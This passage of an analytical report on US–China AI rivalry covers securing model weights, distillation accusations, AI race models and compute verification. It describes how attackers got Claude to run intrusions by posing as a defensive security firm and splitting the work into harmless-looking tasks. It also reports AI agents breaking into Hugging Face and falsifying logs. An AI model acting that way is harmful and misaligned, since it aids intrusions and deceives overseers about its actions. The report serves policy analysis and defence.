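| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
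| SL3 | Operations by criminal syndicates, and theft by insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks for training and research |

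The step from SL2 to SL3 matters because SL2 offers no protection against disloyal employees. The interviewed experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but they disagreed much more about what the most capable states could do, so the requirements for SL4 and SL5 are less certain. RAND also describes its lists of measures as starting points rather than a standard, and a laboratory that implemented every SL3 measure could still lose its weights to a criminal group.

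### Slowing the file down

A hardware limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up about 1 terabyte. Copying it out at 1 gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours. If the machines that hold the weights can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 100 days, and the thief has to avoid detection the whole time.

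Storing each number in 4 bits would cut this to 50 days, usually with some loss of quality. The best Chinese models trail American ones by more than 100 days, so an American model that took 100 days to steal could still be better than any of them.

The limit is practical for models that produce text because text takes up little space. A token is about 4 bytes, so a server that continuously produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 3.5 gigabytes a day. But a popular model runs on many servers. If 1,000 servers each had their own allowance of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controlled them all could copy a different piece of the file from each and have all of it in 2.4 hours. The laboratory therefore has to limit the total as well, or check that the outgoing data consists of answers to users.

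Such limits interfere with ordinary work. Engineers need to back up models, move new versions between data centres, and send copies to the cloud companies that sell access to them. These transfers cannot wait 100 days, so the laboratory has to allow exceptions, which an attacker will try to use. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations may also produce far more data than the limit allows.

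A limit at one site also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, stealing a copy from a less careful partner, or copying the model's abilities by sending it queries. It doesn't protect trade secrets either, because the text of Ding's 2,000 pages would come to only a few megabytes, less than a thousandth of one day's allowance.

### What levels have the laboratories reached?

The leading developers say little in public about their security. Anthropic was fairly specific in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security standard. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including early limits on outgoing data, and that the standard was meant to stop most attackers other than states. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, so it was narrower than RAND's SL3.

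Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 uses RAND's levels as targets, with higher targets for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These targets don't show how secure Google's systems are now. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its own security requirements and doesn't use the RAND scale. OpenAI told Reuters in late 2026 that it regularly reviews the security of its internal tools and keeps its most sensitive work in separate, tightly restricted code repositories.

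Outside assessments are not very informative either. *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have begun SL4, but adds that nobody states this publicly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, said of the field in November 2026, "We are not able to adequately secure AI developments" (Hayes, *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*). Neither statement is an audit, and without one outsiders have to rely mostly on the companies' own descriptions.

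### When AI does the hacking

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but China denied this. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

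Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret.

Security researchers criticised the report because it contained no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses or malicious files the attackers used. Defenders use these to check their own systems for the same attackers, and outsiders could have used them to check Anthropic's account. Some critics doubted that Claude had worked so independently, and pointed out that the group relied on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Others suspected that the report was marketing or an attempt to encourage regulation. The criticism applies mostly to the attribution to China and the 80–90% figure, neither of which outsiders can verify.

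Two intrusions in 2026 are better evidence that AI can do much of this work. In July, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code.

In October the security start-up Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic's business systems. Its human researchers had tried for several days without success, but its AI agents found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Inc. Russia, relaying a Washington Post report, adds that the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said the agents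 got no source code or weights, and that it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It thought Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security, but Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, called the finding serious.

Hacktron and Cathedral sell security services, so they benefit from the publicity. But OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reported real findings to them. Neither Hacktron nor Cathedral is known to have reached any model weights, so the bigger worry is theft of training methods, which employees discuss in messages and write into code.

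AI makes RAND's lower classes of attacker more dangerous, because a small group can now do work that used to require a large team. AI agents can also quickly search a repository like OpenAI's, which was so large and complicated that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything useful in it. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses too, but they have to repair them before an attacker gets in.

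### What tighter security costs

Security work takes people away from building models. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Reuters also found that employees had warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, who left the company in April, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and treats it as a matter of national importance.

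Stricter access rules also slow research directly. If only one team can see the results of an experiment, another may waste weeks repeating it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly because it helps them recruit.

Secrecy meant to stop spies can also limit outside review. Hayes reports that Anthropic cited concerns about China when it heavily redacted an independent report on its AI progress. The deleted passages may have been sensitive, but readers can't check and have to trust Anthropic's judgment.

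The laboratories also screen their staff. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of employees and job candidates because of fears about Chinese spying. In July 2025 it reported that OpenAI had added fingerprint checks and restricted discussion of some projects to approved staff. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic went much further, applying even to the company's foreign employees.

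Checking a candidate's outside employers and financial interests is reasonable, and might have exposed Ding's work for the Chinese start-ups. But treating people as suspects because of their nationality could drive researchers to Chinese companies, and the United States would then lose the knowledge that screening is meant to protect. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo. One Chinese researcher, Yao Shunyu, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and said one reason was Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation".

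Focusing on Chinese staff would also miss spies of other nationalities. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Reuters reported that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The charge is unproven. Limits on downloads and access apply to every employee, and they would probably have stopped Ding sooner than closer scrutiny based on his nationality.

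## How much can a rival copy by querying a model?

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into its developer's systems. It asks the model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI has complained since early 2025 that Chinese developers do this with its models, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US government made similar accusations. There is good evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, but much less evidence of how much this has improved their models.

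### From answers to training data

Distillation takes four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, that cover the skills it wants.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers.
3. It filters out answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly written. It can often do this automatically, for example by running the code the teacher wrote.
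4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers word by word.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

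Originally, distillation meant something more exact. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the student learned to match all of them by minimising

loss = −Σ p(word) × log q(word)

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. If the teacher gives "therefore" 70% and "so" 20%, the student learns that both are reasonable. A customer who only receives the text sees "therefore" and nothing else, so the loss shrinks to −log q("therefore") and the student learns less from each word. For this reason Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for what developers do today.

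The student can learn from the teacher's reasoning text as well as its final answers. This text contains the intermediate steps the teacher writes before answering, which help most on hard problems. The teacher can also grade the student's own answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make highly graded answers more likely, so the student can improve without imitating the teacher's wording. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

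Companies routinely distil their own models, because a small model trained by a large one is much cheaper to run. CNAS (2026) cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions, and notes that OpenAI sells customers tools for distillation. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

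### The accusations

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said it had detected new methods designed to get around its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

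Anthropic reported far larger numbers in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Developer | Exchanges, February post | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May–July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
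| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

The September figures add up to 189.9 million exchanges. In June, Anthropic told two senators about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). The September count covers some of the same dates, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

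Anthropic alleges that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning and used the text to train three versions of Qwen. At its peak, the operation used more than 3,500 accounts and produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba also allegedly used Claude as an ordinary engineering assistant to help build its systems for developing models.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, passed off the replies as their own models' work, and saved the exchanges for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user who was analysing surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu and apparently didn't know that the footage data was going to an American company. Anthropic assesses that this user was likely affiliated with China's army. If so, the army was a customer of Moonshot's, but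 that doesn't show that Moonshot was copying Claude on the army's behalf.

In April, a White House memo named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, named individual companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and wrote that it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

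The claim that Beijing knows companies are distilling American models is much weaker than the claim that it directs them to. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for the article in The Straits Times. It found that Beijing encourages distillation to spread cheap AI through industry, but doesn't tell companies in government documents to distil American models.

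China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In private talks in Chengdu in July, however, Chinese officials told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments.

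The accused companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for Global Times. In September, CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* included no reply from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### Can outsiders check the attribution?

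Anthropic has described its evidence but published little of it. In February it said it had linked accounts to companies through internet addresses, payment methods, synchronised traffic and the data attached to requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic also said other companies had seen some of the same activity on their platforms.

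These are reasonable grounds for identifying a customer, but an outsider would need the account records to check them. Anthropic's September report lists web domains and a network address for a fraudulent dating-app business, but nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Publishing such details would help the accused companies hide better next time. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long supported export controls, so it would benefit if readers accepted its accusations without proof.

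The agencies' advisory provides some support, since it covers four American developers' models and the government can see intelligence that Anthropic can't. But the agencies don't publish the data behind the models and skills they name, and they list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after both, so the agencies either meant later versions of R1 and V3 or made a mistake.

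The best independent evidence comes from Chinese researchers. In an April 2025 paper that Reuters found, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. This confirms the practice, but not the fake accounts or the scale. China's internet regulator has also inquired into whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed users' queries to Claude, which suggests that officials took at least that allegation seriously.

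### How large are 151 million exchanges?

Developers use distilled data mostly after the main training run, when they teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* gives approximate sizes for three public datasets of this kind:

| Dataset | Prompts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million |
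| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion |

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February post are about an eighth of the number of prompts in OpenThoughts 3. They might be enough to improve a narrow skill but would be a small part of a frontier developer's data. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 126 times the number of prompts in OpenThoughts 3.

However, an exchange is not the same as a training example. A model working on a programming task can go through dozens of exchanges before it finishes. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's traffic served their customers, and most of Z.ai's was used to clean up text it had already collected. If Alibaba kept one exchange in a hundred, and each was as long as an average OpenThoughts example (about 8,300 tokens), it would have 1.5 million examples totalling 12.5 billion tokens. That would still be a bigger dataset than OpenThoughts 3,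 but less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek V3's main training run. Alibaba would therefore still have had to build a strong model first.

### How much does the copying help?

Anthropic makes the strongest claim, saying its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. But it has published no scores or dataset sizes with these claims, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains were or which skills failed to transfer.

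A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The White House's April memo was more cautious, saying that distilled products could appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS.

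Some AI developers think the effect is overstated. Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. He says the big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems with answers a computer can check. The model tries many solutions, and training reinforces the ones that work. This takes a lot of computing power, which Chinese developers lack. Beren also thinks Chinese companies could pay local experts to write similar data, but distil because it's far cheaper and easier.

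Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly expects that ending distillation would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent developers such as Moonshot than for large technology companies that have their own data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* points out that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to distil from, which reduces the need for Claude or GPT.

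The developers' behaviour is evidence that the data is worth something, though. If Anthropic is right, they kept replacing thousands of banned accounts and switched quickly to its newest model. The data may also become more valuable, since Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that as AI does more of the research on new AI, a better copied model gives its owner a better start on the next one.

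Distillation is probably more useful for catching up than for taking the lead. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying on it too much would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. To get ahead, a company needs methods the leader lacks, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the most notable ones have come from the companies with the most compute. So distillation may be one reason China is only six to eight months behind, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

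### Defences and their cost to honest users

A developer can look for suspicious traffic, such as accounts that run nonstop or new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and then ask those customers for proof of identity. But an honest company that runs automated jobs overnight may look much the same, and some people will not want to hand over an identity document to use a chatbot.

A developer can also hide the reasoning text. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful both for training a rival model and for a customer who wants to find out where Claude went wrong. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly found ways to recover the full text, so Anthropic stopped new accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation. Some programmers will have had legitimate reasons to make such edits.

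The three agencies recommend altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. Developers could also switch these users to a weaker model without telling them, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports. This is the most troubling defence for honest users, because a customer wrongly suspected of copying would pay for the best model and get a worse one, with no way of knowing.

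Shared warnings between companies burden users less and address the risk that one company's defences may just send the copying elsewhere. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up on copying the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

None of these measures stops a developer from buying records of other people's conversations with a model. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors whose sources had logged users' exchanges with Claude. Those users may have been legitimate, so nothing in their traffic would have revealed the copying.

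### Is it illegal?

Distillation itself is not illegal, but a customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers breaks Anthropic's terms of service, and Anthropic can close the account or sue. Suing a company in China would be slow and the outcome uncertain. Copyright offers little help, because US law protects works by human authors and a model's answers mostly don't qualify. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation either. Using stolen credit cards and passwords, as Anthropic describes, would be a crime however the answers were used.

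American developers are in an awkward position to complain about unauthorised copying. When Fortune (2026) covered the February accusations, it compared them with Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. Neither those authors nor Anthropic had given permission for the copying. The comparison weakens the argument that Chinese companies commit theft when they train on other people's work, though it doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts.

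China's Commerce Ministry alleges that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. In at least one clear case, the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early training of its Inkling model. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia, notes that Thinking Machines could do this legally because Kimi is an open model. The ministry is right that companies in both countries use the technique, but Thinking Machines did not breach Moonshot's terms.

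US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft. In June the Commerce Department had held off listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though a government committee had reportedly found the company a national security risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities*. When BIS listed an Alibaba subsidiary in November, it cited chip diversion.

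An Entity List designation wouldn't stop Americans from downloading a company's models. Treasury sanctions could forbid Americans to do business with the company. A ban on the models would hurt American companies that build on them, and nearly 200 US start-ups have asked the government not to cut off access. A ban would also do little about weights people have already downloaded.

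## Does rivalry between states make them cut safety?

Theft and distillation help a rival catch up, while export controls hold it back. This affects safety because a developer with a competitor close behind has less time to test a model and fix its faults. The pressure is strongest if the developer, or its government, thinks coming second is almost as bad as a disaster, and American officials often talk as though it is. But developers don't always respond to competition by cutting safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

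### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

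Each team values the possible outcomes as follows:

- Its own safe win is worth 1.
- A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's win is as bad as a disaster).
- A disaster is worth 0.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. The follower therefore compares two expected values:

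overtaking = s − D

losing = s × (1 − e)

These are equal when s = D/e. If the leader took more precautions than that, the follower would do better by cutting its own safety and winning. The leader therefore chooses D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Overtaking and losing are then both worth 0.2 to the follower. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, overtaking would be worth 0.4 and losing only 0.3, so the follower would cut its own safety to win. With e = 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

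This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know each other's capabilities. In the first example, the teams could also get stuck at lower levels of safety, so 60% is the lowest risk at which neither team would want to change its choice.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The paper finds, surprisingly, that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table below applies the paper's formulas to two teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. A higher µ makes capability matter more relative to precautions. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a team then gives up a smaller proportion of its score to reach a given level of safety.

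| Enmity (e) | µ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

If a team doesn't know where it stands, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, and it adds danger in every case where the team would have won anyway. A team that knows a rival is right behind can see that a small cut may decide the race. But full knowledge also lets a team with a comfortable lead cut safety less, which is why the last column shows a safer outcome than the one before it in the second row.

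More competitors usually increase the risk. In the first row, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67% when everyone knows everything.

These results depend heavily on three assumptions. The first is that the winner takes everything, so a dangerous AI built by the runner-up can't hurt anyone. The second is that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice some safety work also makes a model more reliable and easier to sell. The third is that the teams choose only once, so they can't learn from a near miss or agree to slow down together.

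The model also measures a lead and precautions in the same units. If complete safety would delay an AI system by one year, a six-month lead would be D = 0.5. If it would take three years, the same lead would be 0.17. Nobody knows how long the delay would really be, so the percentages illustrate how the incentives work and aren't forecasts.

### What export controls and espionage change

Controls that slow the follower increase D. With e at 0.5, raising D from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.6. But controls can also make the two sides more hostile, which raises e. If e also rises to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

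A longer lead also helps only if the leader spends it on precautions. In the model the leader does, because winning sooner brings no extra reward, but a real company gains customers by releasing earlier. Keeping chips from China doesn't reduce the pressure that OpenAI and Anthropic put on each other, and a leading American developer's closest competitor is usually another American one. Since GPT-4, no AI model has led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months, while the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind in mid-2026.

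Theft and distillation reduce D, and a spy also learns how advanced the leader is. That knowledge makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high, but it can make the race safer when enmity is lower, because a follower that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks.

However, secrecy makes it harder to agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can agree to pace their research but can't see each other's newest AI abilities until release. A longer delay before release lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Ignorance of rivals' progress may reduce the danger among teams that can't cooperate, but teams that want to cooperate need to know what the others are doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is itself likely to promote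 secrecy.

### Did developers race in 2026?

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused the training of its most capable models after further incidents. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

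The pauses are good evidence that companies will slow down after a visible failure, but weak evidence that they would do so for a danger that hasn't caused any harm yet. A developer that cared only about winning would not have stopped with competitors so close. But the pauses followed failures, and some covered only part of a company's work. OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. The race model also leaves out the investigations and angry customers that follow a break-in.

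Anthropic's policy comes closer to the model's prediction. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so its commitment to safety shrinks as D does.

Some of the same companies have asked for help slowing down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to admit outside evaluators, for coordination across the industry and for global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Two months later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders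 agree on human control of military SI*. These calls fit the race model too, since a company that fears a disaster but won't stop alone has reason to want everyone to stop.

### The case for staying ahead

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and putting its lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he said "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his term for AI), as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he means this literally, e is close to 1.

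*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when a country sees coming second in a race as an infinite loss, it is rational for that country to remove safeguards and go faster, however large the possible catastrophe.

Trump's claim of a long lead also weakens his case for refusing to slow down, because in the race model a leader that far ahead can take more precautions and still stay ahead. His position makes more sense if the lead is useful in itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that American laboratories' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A better model can find and repair software flaws before a weaker one exploits them, a benefit the race model leaves out.

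Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue the opposite in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They use a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI stays below the highest level of capability the developer can handle safely. Researchers raise that level partly by using current AI to study safety. If competition makes developers replace each generation of AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use it, so developers reach each new level of capability with less safety work done.

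Bessent's argument is strongest for limited dangers such as hacking, where better defences can offset an attacker's progress. It is much weaker if the main danger is developers losing control of their own most capable models, because a faster American programme is then also a source of the risk.

### Could the threat of sabotage slow the race?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think rival states may hold each other back without trusting each other. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If a state gets close to dominating others through AI, those others have a reason to sabotage its project, and a state that expects sabotage may not try to dominate them. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack one another because both would be destroyed.

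Sabotage could start with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model, and go as far as destroying data centres or chip factories, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). States have sabotaged each other before, as in the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's progress and can stop it.

Rival states can see only part of each other's progress. Satellite images can't show that a team has found a much better training method. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from three months to a year and a half, which was Trump's figure, even though most of the models were public. Spies could learn more, since outside researchers reached internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic that year. But if companies improve their security, as RAND recommends, rivals will see less.

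Sabotage may also fail to delay a project for long. The developer can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and move the work to other chips, and its researchers still know how to repeat the work. The attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz disabled about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In AI, a delay of a few months might change who is ahead, but the attacker would have to keep attacking to stay safe.

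Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage could escalate. They also point out that once a state has protected its projects against hacking, only the threat of a physical attack remains. The United Arab Emirates is already planning for such attacks by spreading its Abu Dhabi campus across several sites.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are describing a situation that may soon exist and aren't calling for attacks. They argue that MAIM can prevent escalation if states maintain it carefully. They suggest, for example, that states build data centres away from cities and make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions.

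This only partly answers the objection. Nuclear deterrence lets a government wait, because it can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM it has to act before the rival finishes, so a government unsure how close the rival is may strike too early. The proposal is most convincing against a huge, slow training project that both sides can see, and least convincing when progress comes from better algorithms on ordinary chips.

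### What could inspectors check?

Rivals might instead agree to limit how much compute they use for training, but neither would accept a limit unless it could catch the other cheating. Three kinds of checks could work together:

| Check | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each country declares its data centres, and the other compares the list with satellite images, power use and chip sales | A large undeclared site, or a declared one that has grown | Many small sites, and what the chips are computing |
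| Inspectors visit and count chips | More powerful chips than declared, or connections suited to a large training run | Chips kept elsewhere, and changes between visits |
| Chips keep records of their use | A forbidden training run on declared chips | Anything done on undeclared chips |

The records matter because a forbidden run would be easy to hide inside a legal data centre. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need roughly 32,500 H100s, which would draw about 36 megawatts, less than 4% of a 1-gigawatt site's power. Satellite images wouldn't show the difference between this run and the site's other work.

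Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to keep such records without giving the weights to the inspectors' government. Chips would regularly save a short digital fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and they would check that it reproduced the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips had worked on an undeclared run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

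1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Undeclared chips are the bigger problem. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is about 40 times what the forbidden run would need. Nvidia's sales records would also miss the chips that China makes itself. Location checks would help only with chips that inspectors already know about.

Inspections also create a risk of spying, because an inspector who can see how a developer trains its models can take that knowledge back to their own country. And as training methods improve, the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

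### The US–China dialogue

Published accounts of the talks between Washington and Beijing mention none of these checks. The first AI talks between the two governments were in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

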